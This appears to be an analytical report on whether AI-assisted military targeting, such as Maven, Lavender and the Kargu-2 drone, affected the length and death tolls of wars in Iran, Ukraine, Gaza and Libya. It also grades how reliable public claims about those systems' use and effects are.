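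If AI made wars much deadlier, worldwide death totals might rise as more armies adopted it, but the two main totals for 2025 moved in opposite directions. UCDP counted about 244,600 deaths, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated that deaths fell about 4%, from 249,000 to 238,000. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* also lists AI-assisted targeting among the methods armies now use routinely.

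Massacres in Sudan explain the increase in UCDP's total. The armed group that took the city of El Fasher did not need software to find its victims. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports that deliberate killings of civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500, mainly because of the violence around El Fasher. Excluding all deliberate killings of civilians, UCDP's total fell by about 3%, much like SIPRI's.

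Small changes from year to year are unreliable because UCDP revises its totals as more evidence arrives. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg originally put its 2024 total at almost 160,000, about 27,000 below the current figure.

Rustad finds that the past five years had more battle deaths than the twenty years before 2021. The worst of those years was 2022, with 276,893 deaths by heltaher's count, and Ethiopia accounted for 59% of them. Russia invaded Ukraine the same year, long before AI guidance was common on drones. Battle deaths had therefore risen sharply before AI-enabled targeting could have affected them much.

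### How wars have ended since the 1970s

According to Vision of Humanity's *The rise of endless wars*, published by the Institute for Economics and Peace, about 20% of conflicts that ended in the 1970s died down without a victory or an agreement. By the 2010s, nearly 70% did. Clear victories became rarer, while the number of conflicts that ended in a ceasefire stayed about the same.

The institute gives several reasons for the change. During the Cold War, American or Soviet support often helped one side win. In the 1990s, the United States was strong enough to push many enemies into peace agreements, but it has since become less willing to intervene. More outside powers now back the fighters, and the average number of warring pairs in each conflict has almost doubled. AI can't have caused a change that was already so far along before most armies used it in targeting.

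Most of those conflicts were civil wars, and many were small, since UCDP includes any with at least 25 deaths in a year. They are an imperfect guide to wars between states, of which UCDP recorded eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Still, the recent wars in the table look similar. Only the war in Nagorno-Karabakh had an obvious winner. Ethiopia's government and the Tigrayan leadership signed a peace agreement. Most of the other wars either continue or stopped with a ceasefire that left the main dispute unresolved. Two of those ceasefires have already failed, the one in Lebanon after about 15 months and the one that ended the June 2025 war with Iran after eight.

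### Iran in 2026

Admiral Cooper of US Central Command has said that AI cut "processes that used to take hours and sometimes days" to seconds. Vision of Humanity, which reports the remark, counts 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours of the Iran war. The attackers also controlled the air and had spent months preparing their target lists, so the war was a favorable test of whether faster targeting can end a war quickly.

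An Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. President Trump said on 1 March that 48 Iranian leaders were dead. But the government did not collapse. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and Iranian units, which had planned to fight without central direction, fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Iran also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and fuel prices rose worldwide.

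On 6 March Trump demanded unconditional surrender. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former chief nuclear negotiator. On 25 March Pakistani officials delivered a 15-point American proposal that would have ended Iran's nuclear programme and limited its missiles in return for sanctions relief. Iran refused, and demanded reparations and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. It also rejected a 45-day truce that Pakistan proposed on 5 April. Trump threatened to destroy the country's bridges and power plants, and on 8 April a two-week ceasefire began.

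Israel bombed Lebanon heavily on the day of the ceasefire, insisting that the agreement did not apply there, and Iran closed the strait again. Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the US Navy began to blockade Iran. Trump nevertheless extended the truce indefinitely on 21 April. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final settlement.

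The fighting resumed on 8 July, three weeks into that period, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. Trump declared the truce over that week, even though both governments had agreed to keep talking (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began their own offensive, and in October they fired drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

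The talks showed some movement in November, when Iran reportedly offered to spare Gulf states' ships in return for billions of dollars frozen in Qatar and seemed to drop its demand to control the strait, according to International Business Times' *Iran reportedly offers to stop attacks on Gulf vessels* (2026). International Business Times' *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says* (2026) reports that by 3 December US officials put the renewed blockade's cost to Iran at more than $33 billion, and that Iran's crude exports had fallen to almost nothing but its attacks were escalating. On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said, "There is no trust." The next day ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled and the strikes as less intense than in the spring.

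The bombing may well have helped bring about the April ceasefire, but both sides had reasons to stop. According to some press accounts, the United States pushed Pakistan to arrange the truce. High fuel prices were hurting American voters, and the military was using up expensive missiles. So the United States, which had the faster targeting, may have wanted a pause as much as the side it was bombing.

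Iran's demands are better evidence of what the campaign achieved politically. Before the war, the two governments had been negotiating about Iran's nuclear programme. After four weeks of bombing and the deaths of dozens of leaders, Iran was also demanding reparations and the strait. In the first month, then, killing leaders had not shortened the war by producing more flexible successors. The reported concession in November came while a naval blockade was cutting off Iran's oil income, and a blockade does not require finding thousands of targets a day.

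The strait also shows why destroying many targets quickly may not be enough. Suppose Iran could attack ships from 1,000 places, and the allies destroyed 950 of them. The other 50 would still threaten ships, and many owners would keep their tankers in port.

Better targeting also did not keep the war from hurting American voters, who felt it mainly through fuel prices. The official count of American dead was only 23, and losing few soldiers can make a government readier to go on fighting. But the Republicans lost control of Congress in November, and many observers partly blamed the war and its effect on prices.

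Supporters of fast targeting could reply that 38 days is a short time to do so much damage to a country of Iran's size, and that a slower campaign might have meant a longer war. That is possible, but NATO bombed Yugoslavia at a slower pace and without AI for 78 days in 1999, and Yugoslav troops then left Kosovo as NATO had demanded. That demand covered only one province, while the aims in Iran at first included regime change, which is much harder to achieve by bombing.

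### Have losses moved Russia or Ukraine towards terms?

Better targeting could push Russia towards a settlement if its army lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, has said that about 450,000 people signed military contracts in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. He has an interest in reporting high numbers. If the 2025 figure is right, Russia recruited at least 33,000 people a month, close to CSIS's estimate of 35,000 casualties a month.

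An army can suffer as many casualties as it gains recruits and still grow, because some of the wounded return to duty. The next table assumes that 35 of every 100 casualties die, which is the drone branch's ratio for 8 November, and that half of the wounded never return to duty. It also assumes that Russia still recruited 33,000 people a month in autumn 2026.

| Month | Casualties | Permanent losses | Change in the army's size |
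|---|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 35,000 | about 23,600 | up 9,400 |
| October 2026 | 54,400 | about 36,700 | down 3,700 |
| November 2026 | 68,104 | about 46,000 | down 13,000 |

On these assumptions, the Russian army starts to shrink when casualties exceed about 49,000 a month, which did not happen until October 2026. If three quarters of the wounded return to duty instead of half, permanent losses in November were about 34,900 and the army barely shrank.

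Even if Russia lost 13,000 soldiers a month, the losses would take a long time to decide the war. President Putin said in 2025 that more than 700,000 Russian soldiers were at the front. At November's rate, a force that size would take more than a year to lose a quarter of its soldiers, and the government could meanwhile raise signing bonuses or call up reservists.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers has less to do with Russian targeting. CSIS roughly estimates that Ukraine suffered 4,000 casualties a month in early 2026, far fewer than the tens of thousands of people it conscripts. Fedorov told parliament in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Heavy losses and fear of drones probably contribute to desertion, but so do exhaustion and the lack of a fixed date for going home.

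There is no sign in the negotiations that Russia softened its position as its losses rose. Ynetnews' *Putin meets Witkoff and Kushner in Moscow* (2026) reported in September that talks had been stalled since February, with deep gaps over territory. During those months, Hornet drones began to damage Russian supply lines. Russian, Ukrainian and American officials finally held three-way talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, just after the day of Russia's heaviest losses in the war. Raufoglu's *US, Russia, Ukraine To Resume Peace Talks Amid Doubts Over Breakthrough* had reported that analysts expected little because the sides were far apart on a ceasefire and on security guarantees for Ukraine.

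The first day's session lasted almost four hours, according to ABC News' *Russia and Ukraine hold nearly 4 hours of US-mediated talks* (2026). RFE/RL's *US Envoys To Meet Putin And Zelenskyy Following Abu Dhabi Talks* reports that Russia and Ukraine attacked each other with drones that night. In *Abu Dhabi Talks Advance Diplomacy, Not Peace*, Raufoglu judges that the meeting produced a modest humanitarian agreement but little progress towards ending the war.

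A week later, Putin ruled out territorial concessions but invited European leaders to Moscow, according to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers* (2026). By early December the United States and European governments were drafting peace "concepts" to show to Russia. Trump envoy Jared Kushner says Russia has expressed a wish for a "permanent peace" (Vivdych, 2026, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*). When he told senators at a closed briefing that Putin sees NATO as aimed at him, members of both parties reportedly answered, "It is!" Russian officials were meanwhile refusing to deal with the French and British leaders because of a fake transcript of a conversation between them. Meduza's sources close to the Kremlin traced the idea to a contractor for Putin's administration.

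Losses and talks rose together in the autumn, but the talks may have caused some of the losses. Rushton notes that Russia has repeatedly stepped up its attacks before peace efforts. If it does so to negotiate from a stronger position, a record month of casualties just before a summit is not evidence that casualties led Russia to negotiate.

The American envoys relied on a different threat, warning Moscow that the next Congress would be tougher and might send Ukraine more aid, according to UNITED24 Media's *Trump Envoys Tell Moscow Time Is Running Out for Ukraine Peace Deal*. There is no public sign yet that attrition has worked, but Russia's losses could still be changing its calculations in private. The lack of concessions by December doesn't prove that attrition has failed, because governments sometimes make no serious offer for years and then settle suddenly, as Fearon and Jin's model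 predicts.

### How the Gaza ceasefire came about

Israel had the clearest lead in targeting of the armies in the table, and its enemy had no air defences, but the war in Gaza still lasted two years. Israeli soldiers on patrol in Rafah killed Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024 after running into him without knowing who he was, and the fighting continued. The outgoing and incoming US administrations both pressed for a truce, which began in January 2025 and ended on 18 March when Israel resumed its bombing.

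The October ceasefire followed a failed Israeli strike on Hamas officials in Doha, the capital of Qatar. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a building where the officials were discussing an American ceasefire proposal. The strike missed the senior negotiators and killed five lower-ranking Hamas members and a Qatari security officer. Qatar was mediating in the war and hosts the largest American base in the region. Kushner later told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Trump felt the Israelis were getting out of control.

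On 29 September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called Qatar's prime minister from the White House to apologise, and accepted Trump's 20-point plan for Gaza. Qatar, Egypt and Turkey pressed Hamas, which agreed on 3 October to release all the hostages and negotiate over the rest of the plan. The ceasefire took effect a week later. Hamas freed the last 20 living hostages on 13 October, and Israel released nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and detainees and withdrew its troops to an agreed line.

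Israeli officials credit military pressure for the ceasefire, with some reason. Hamas had lost most of its commanders, its allies in Lebanon and Iran were much weaker, and Israeli troops had begun a new offensive in Gaza City in September. But Hamas had been under severe pressure for most of two years. The new factor in September was stronger pressure from the United States on Israel and from regional governments on Hamas. The plan also postponed the details of Hamas's disarmament, Israel's central demand, so Hamas could stop fighting without first giving up its weapons.

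AI-enabled targeting played at most an indirect part in ending the war. The mass strikes on junior fighters' homes had stopped at least 18 months before the ceasefire. They may have weakened Hamas, but they also left Israel more isolated, and it is hard to tell which effect did more to end the war.

### Few wars, strong armies and limited aims

Whether wars with reported AI use have been shorter than others depends on how one counts them. The seven such wars in the table have a median length of about nine months, compared with about two years for the three wars with little AI. But if the two rounds of fighting in Lebanon are counted as one war and the two in Iran as another, the AI group has five wars with a median of two years, and the gap disappears.

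The seven wars are also far from independent tests, because Israel fought in five of them, with similar software, similar commanders and overlapping enemies. Anything unusual about how Israel fights will therefore look like an effect of AI.

In most of these wars, the side with AI was also already stronger. Israel would have had much better aircraft and intelligence than Hamas or Hezbollah even without machine learning. Strong air forces can start and stop a bombing campaign almost whenever they choose, which produces short wars, and they kill more people than they lose. Ukraine is the main exception, because both armies have AI and neither dominates the air. That war has lasted longer than any other in the table.

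Limited aims explain some of the shortest wars. India wanted to punish Pakistan for an attack that killed 26 people in Kashmir, not to conquer territory, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They stopped fighting after four days. A government that wants only to hit a list of targets can declare success once it has hit them, and targeting software might help it do that sooner. But the software can't determine how much bombing is enough when an enemy refuses to surrender.

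Israel's two wars with Iran are the best pair in the table for separating the effect of war aims from the effect of technology. The enemy and the air force were the same, and AI tools were in use both times. In June 2025 Israel set out mainly to damage Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and the war was over in 12 days. Eight months later it attacked again, with more targets prepared, the US military fully committed alongside it and Maven in heavy use. This time the allies also hoped to bring down the government, and after more than nine months they had not reached a settlement.

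## How reliable are open-source claims about what AI did?

Comparisons of wars with and without AI-enabled targeting rely mostly on public claims about which armies used it. Those claims are fairly reliable about which systems exist. They are much less reliable about whether a system took part in a particular strike, and they almost never establish that it changed the result. Three of the most repeated claims go well beyond the evidence for them. They concern a drone in Libya, Maven's accuracy in Iran and how much work one person can now do.

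### Existence, use and effect

Suppose an army publishes a video of a strike on a truck, and a newspaper credits Maven with finding it. A contract shows that the army has Maven, but not that anyone used it to find this truck. The newspaper would need a record of the strike, or an account from someone who worked on it, to show that. Even a complete record might not show that Maven made a difference, because an analyst watching the same drone video might have noticed the truck a minute later.

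Maven's existence is easy to confirm. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related programme, according to CSIS, and Katrina Manson told Tech Policy Press that the army had given her an unclassified demonstration. The number of people who use it is less certain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by taking a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. At that rate, there would have been over 60,000 by the end of March 2026. But Manson put the number of accounts at more than 25,000 in an interview that month, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Her figure may have been out of date, or growth may have slowed.

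Evidence that AI was used in a particular strike is much rarer. Manson describes a case in Ukraine in which the Americans reported a suspected Russian mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. This connects American intelligence to the strike but doesn't show whether an algorithm or an analyst found the target, and Manson heard the story from others.

Official claims about what AI did tend to use vague verbs. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven and a second system, the War Data Platform, had "enabled" US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting time from days to seconds (Stanley 2026). "Enabled" could mean that the software found a target nobody knew about, or that an officer viewed an already known target in Maven.

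Outside observers often infer the role of AI from the pace of the bombing. Airwars said the exact role was unclear, but thought the pace suggested that AI was probably feeding American target banks. Al-Monitor (2026) wrote that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role. These are reasonable guesses about whether AI was used, but they aren't evidence that AI caused the pace, because they are based on the pace.

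### What wreckage and video can show

A captured drone is good evidence of what an army has built. If investigators open a Russian V2U and find a camera connected to a processor that can run recognition software, they know the drone could have looked for targets itself. The processor alone can't show what the drone did on its last flight. The memory might reveal more, such as a trained model or a log of who had control.

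According to Frontliner, the first confirmed combat use of a Russian Shahed attack drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system was on 19 June 2025. Those parts would let software guide the drone or let a person fly it by radio, and the wreck could look the same either way. Sometimes there is no wreck to examine. When Russia said in 2023 that it had added AI to its Lancet drone, the only supporting evidence was promotional videos and Russian media reports.

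In video of a strike, a box around a target suggests that software was tracking it, but a pilot may still have been steering the drone. Terminal guidance matters most when jamming cuts the drone's link to its pilot, which usually also stops the video before impact. The flights that would best show the software at work may therefore leave no footage of the impact unless a second drone was filming.

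Armies also choose what to publish. If a unit launches 100 drones, hits with 50, and posts 19 of the hits and one of the misses, viewers see a success rate of 95% when the actual rate was 50%. Selective publication is not new. Juan González, a host of Democracy Now!, recalled that the United States had distributed footage of "smart bomb" hits around the world during both of its wars with Iraq.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

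The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back commander Khalifa Haftar's troops in 2020. The panel wrote that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

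The passage names no incident, place or victim. The word "or" means that people flying larger drones could have carried out the attacks, and "remotely engaged" could suggest a person at the controls. A weapon that can attack without a data link may still have had one at the time. The panel's listed sources on the campaign include confidential military sources, UN reporting, published studies and social media commentary. For the Kargu-2 itself, the panel refers readers to an infographic about it. The panel says it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, but the drones may have arrived earlier.

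The press noticed the passage more than two months after publication. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed" in the next sentence. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* kept the doubt in its headline. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* said the panel had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. It quoted the panel but replaced the words about combat drones with an ellipsis, which removed the other possible explanation. The campaign group wants a ban on such weapons, so it had an interest in the stronger reading.

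In a more sceptical article in The Verge, reprinted for law students in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, James Vincent points out that the panel never says outright that autonomous drones killed anyone. But he mistakenly writes that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks. In the panel's text, those words refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

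Vincent quotes experts who disagree about how to read the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, thinks it "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts that the Kargu-2 can work autonomously but says "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald also notes that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute any casualties to a drone. Kallenborn points out that an attack by this drone looks the same whether software or a person is in control, so finding a destroyed convoy would not show which it was.

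The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also concludes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people. According to a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the United Nations declined to comment.

Even if a killing in Libya were confirmed, it might not have been the first by an autonomous weapon. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons sent to the Tripoli government's side, and identified it seven weeks before the Kargu-2. The Libyan case would be new only if a weapon had used software to recognise people or vehicles in a camera image and attacked them without a person choosing the target, which the published evidence does not establish.

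The panel credits advanced Turkish technology with helping to decide the war in western Libya. That technology included frigates, air defences, jammers and signals intelligence, and Turkish advisers came with it, so this assessment is not evidence that autonomous drones changed the outcome.

### Maven's "60% accuracy"

The web page Developments Today says that assessors put Maven's targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that roughly two in five of the system's targets contained serious errors. It credits its reporting to Defense News but doesn't name the assessors.

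Both percentages come from object-identification tests done before the war, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which takes them from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The software succeeded about 60% of the time, and analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps succeeded 84% of the time. Writers often describe this as a test of recognising tanks, but the summary mentions only "objects", so it doesn't confirm that they were tanks.

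Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* partly changes the meaning of the figures. It correctly dates them to 2024 and explains that they measured whether the software could tell, say, a truck from a tree, but it cites them as grounds for concern about Maven's accuracy in Iran. Developments Today omits the date and the test and presents the same two figures as a wartime result. Similarly, the 80% hit rate for AI-guided FPV drones was originally a forecast but was later reported as an achieved rate.

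Recognising objects is only one part of targeting, and the 60% figure for it could mean either the share of objects the software finds or the share of its marks that are correct. Suppose a set of pictures contains 100 tanks, and the software marks 65 objects, 60 of them tanks. It has found 60% of the tanks, but 92% of its marks are correct. If 60% is the share of correct marks, four in ten of the marks an analyst sees are wrong, but the analyst can reject them before anyone plans a strike.

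Many targets in Iran were also buildings at known addresses, so finding them didn't require a recognition model. The database entry for the school in Minab would have been out of date no matter how well Maven recognised vehicles. CSIS also distinguishes Project Maven, which includes the recognition software, from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the software's results alongside other data. A test of Project Maven therefore doesn't give an error rate for the Maven Smart System.

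The software has probably changed since the test as well. Manson writes that, early on, Microsoft found it too hard to sort objects into detailed types and settled for two, people and vehicles. A model with only those two categories couldn't help an officer distinguish a child from a soldier, but she warns that early failures don't represent today's algorithms.

If the error rate in Developments Today were right and applied to all 13,000 American targets, about 5,200 would have had serious errors. Nobody has documented errors on anything like that scale. That doesn't mean Maven was accurate in Iran, because there is no public test of it from the war.

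### One person in two weeks

According to the transcript in Democracy Now!, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on Bloomberg television in March 2026 that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the war with Iran, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

Taken literally, this claim means that the planners of 2003 spent 52 to 104 hours on each target, assuming a 40-hour week, while the planner of 2026 spent 2.4 minutes. The planner of 2026 would therefore be 1,300 to 2,600 times as productive. Sankar then said that the technology makes American soldiers "50 times more productive than the adversary". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the second compares American soldiers with the enemy rather than with earlier planners, but he gave no evidence for either.

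He also didn't say which part of the work the one person did. In 2.4 minutes, a planner might match a weapon to a building that analysts had already identified and checked, but nobody could study an unfamiliar site, consider who lives nearby and get legal approval. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, so the comparison may count all of the preparation for 2003 but only the last stage for 2026.

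Two other comparisons with 2003 give much smaller savings.

| Origin | 2003 | With Maven | Implied saving in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development in the 18th Airborne Corps | Staff planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq war | A tenth as many | 10 times |
| Probasco, on the Scarlet Dragon exercises | More than 2,000 people in the cell for urgent targets | About 20 people | About 100 times |
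| Sankar | 50 to 100 people, six months, 1,000 targets | One person, two weeks, 2,000 targets | 1,300 to 2,600 times |

According to Hvylya's summary of an investigation by The Economist, O'Callaghan, a retired colonel, gave his figure on a podcast and added that the system had improved since. The three comparisons may describe different tasks. If so, all three could be true, but none would be a general measure of how much Maven speeds up targeting.

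The many sources that give the figure of 20 people against 2,000 seem to share one origin. Probasco published it in 2024 without data or a footnote. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated it the same month. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that had published Probasco's study, also repeated it, and CSIS did so in 2026. The figure came from an exercise, but Tech Brew claimed that about 20 people did the work in Iran.

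Army Times also reports a measured time saving from the same exercises. In the first exercise, in late 2020, software found an inflatable tank in satellite images, and the system took 743 minutes to pass its location to a Marine missile unit. A general said in 2024 that this now took less than a minute. This is a real improvement in one step, but like the saving in staff, it may come more from connecting computer systems than from machine learning.

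Each retelling can add errors. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, repeats Sankar's comparison but leaves out that the one person handled twice as many targets. It also says Mythos, an Anthropic model, "reportedly" predicted when Ali Khamenei would be above ground on the day Israel killed him, without saying who reported it. Readers could easily give both claims the same weight, although only Sankar's has an identifiable speaker.

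### Who knows, and who gains

Palantir's staff can see how Maven performs, but the company earns a great deal from it. The ceiling on its main Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Palantir's Sankar credited the technology and the troops for 2,000 strikes in 48 hours. Yet Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven performed in the war. When Palantir's chief executive said in 2024 that Maven had "really changed the history of the world", Lawfare called this "surely corporate hyperbole". Company statements are most useful for learning what a product is designed to do.

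Armed forces have the best evidence, because they hold the records of each strike, but they also want funding and public support, and they have legitimate secrets. Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven, so his testimony was partly a report on his own programme. The White House claimed that every target in Iran was a legitimate military one, but Klare notes that news organisations had published visual evidence of destroyed civilian facilities. Military statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest, or when officers make them before a controversy starts. The Israeli officer who in 2023 described software for rating suspected militants had less reason to be guarded than the spokesmen who answered questions about Lavender a year later.

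Anonymous officers can describe what happened in their own unit, which few other sources can do, but the public can't check who they are, what they saw or whether they have a grudge. Their accounts of Lavender are more credible because several officers described similar practices to different news organisations. But an officer who checked names in one unit doesn't know how many strikes followed across Gaza.

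Airwars and similar monitors have nothing to sell, and they are good at establishing where a strike happened and who died. But they have no access to the software and rely on the armed forces' announcements for the number of targets, so their judgments about the role of AI are outsiders' inferences.

Journalists can bring these kinds of evidence together, and Manson spent several years doing so. Her closest source was Drew Cukor, Maven's founder, who wanted the project to succeed. That access gave her details nobody else had published, including failures, but she still relied partly on the memories of people with reputations to protect. Reporters working quickly also confuse parts of a system. Defense One (2026) objected to popular accounts of Claude's role at US Central Command, pointing out that the chatbot is one part of the larger Maven system. A report that "Claude chose the targets"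 could be based on a source's accurate description of a different piece of software.

### Censorship in the Iran war

Claims about the 2026 war were unusually hard to check from outside because governments on both sides restricted information. The United States pressed the satellite companies Vantor and Planet to delay or withhold pictures of the war zone. Israel required reporters to submit articles and footage to its military censor, who could ban details of where Iranian missiles had landed. Iran imposed its longest internet shutdown and restricted independent journalists.

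In May, the Washington Post used satellite images to identify at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at American bases, far more than the public had known about. Early claims about how well air defences or strikes on Iranian launchers had worked were therefore based on incomplete information about the damage.

Without recent satellite images, researchers can't easily check whether the places on the American target list were military or whether the bombs hit them. Iranians can't easily send out photographs of a bombed house without the internet, and families can't report a death. A low number of documented mistakes is therefore weak evidence that targeting was accurate, though missing pictures are not evidence of hidden mistakes either.

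The role of AI would remain mostly unknown even without any of the restrictions. A clear satellite picture could show that a bomb had destroyed a school instead of a barracks, but not whether software had proposed the building, an analyst had copied it from an old list, or an officer had ignored a warning.

### Grading five claims

This report grades claims about existence, use and effect separately. An A means documents, physical evidence or sources with opposing interests confirm the claim. A B means several people with direct access support it, but no public record does. A C means it depends on inference or on a single source that is unidentified or has a stake in the claim. A D means there is no evidence for it, or the evidence is about something else.

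| Claim | System exists | Army used it as claimed | It had the claimed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drones killed people autonomously in Libya | A | C | D |
| Maven enabled US forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran | A | B | C |
| Maven's targeting was 60% accurate in Iran | A | B | D |
| With Maven, one person planned 2,000 targets in two weeks | A | C | C |
| Lavender led to more strikes on family homes in Gaza | A | B | C |

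The claim that Maven was used gets a B for the campaign as a whole. It would get a C for the strike on the school in Minab, because RUSI only inferred that AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in handling that target. If the Pentagon published the log of how the school became a target, it could raise the grade to an A or show that nobody had used Maven for that target.
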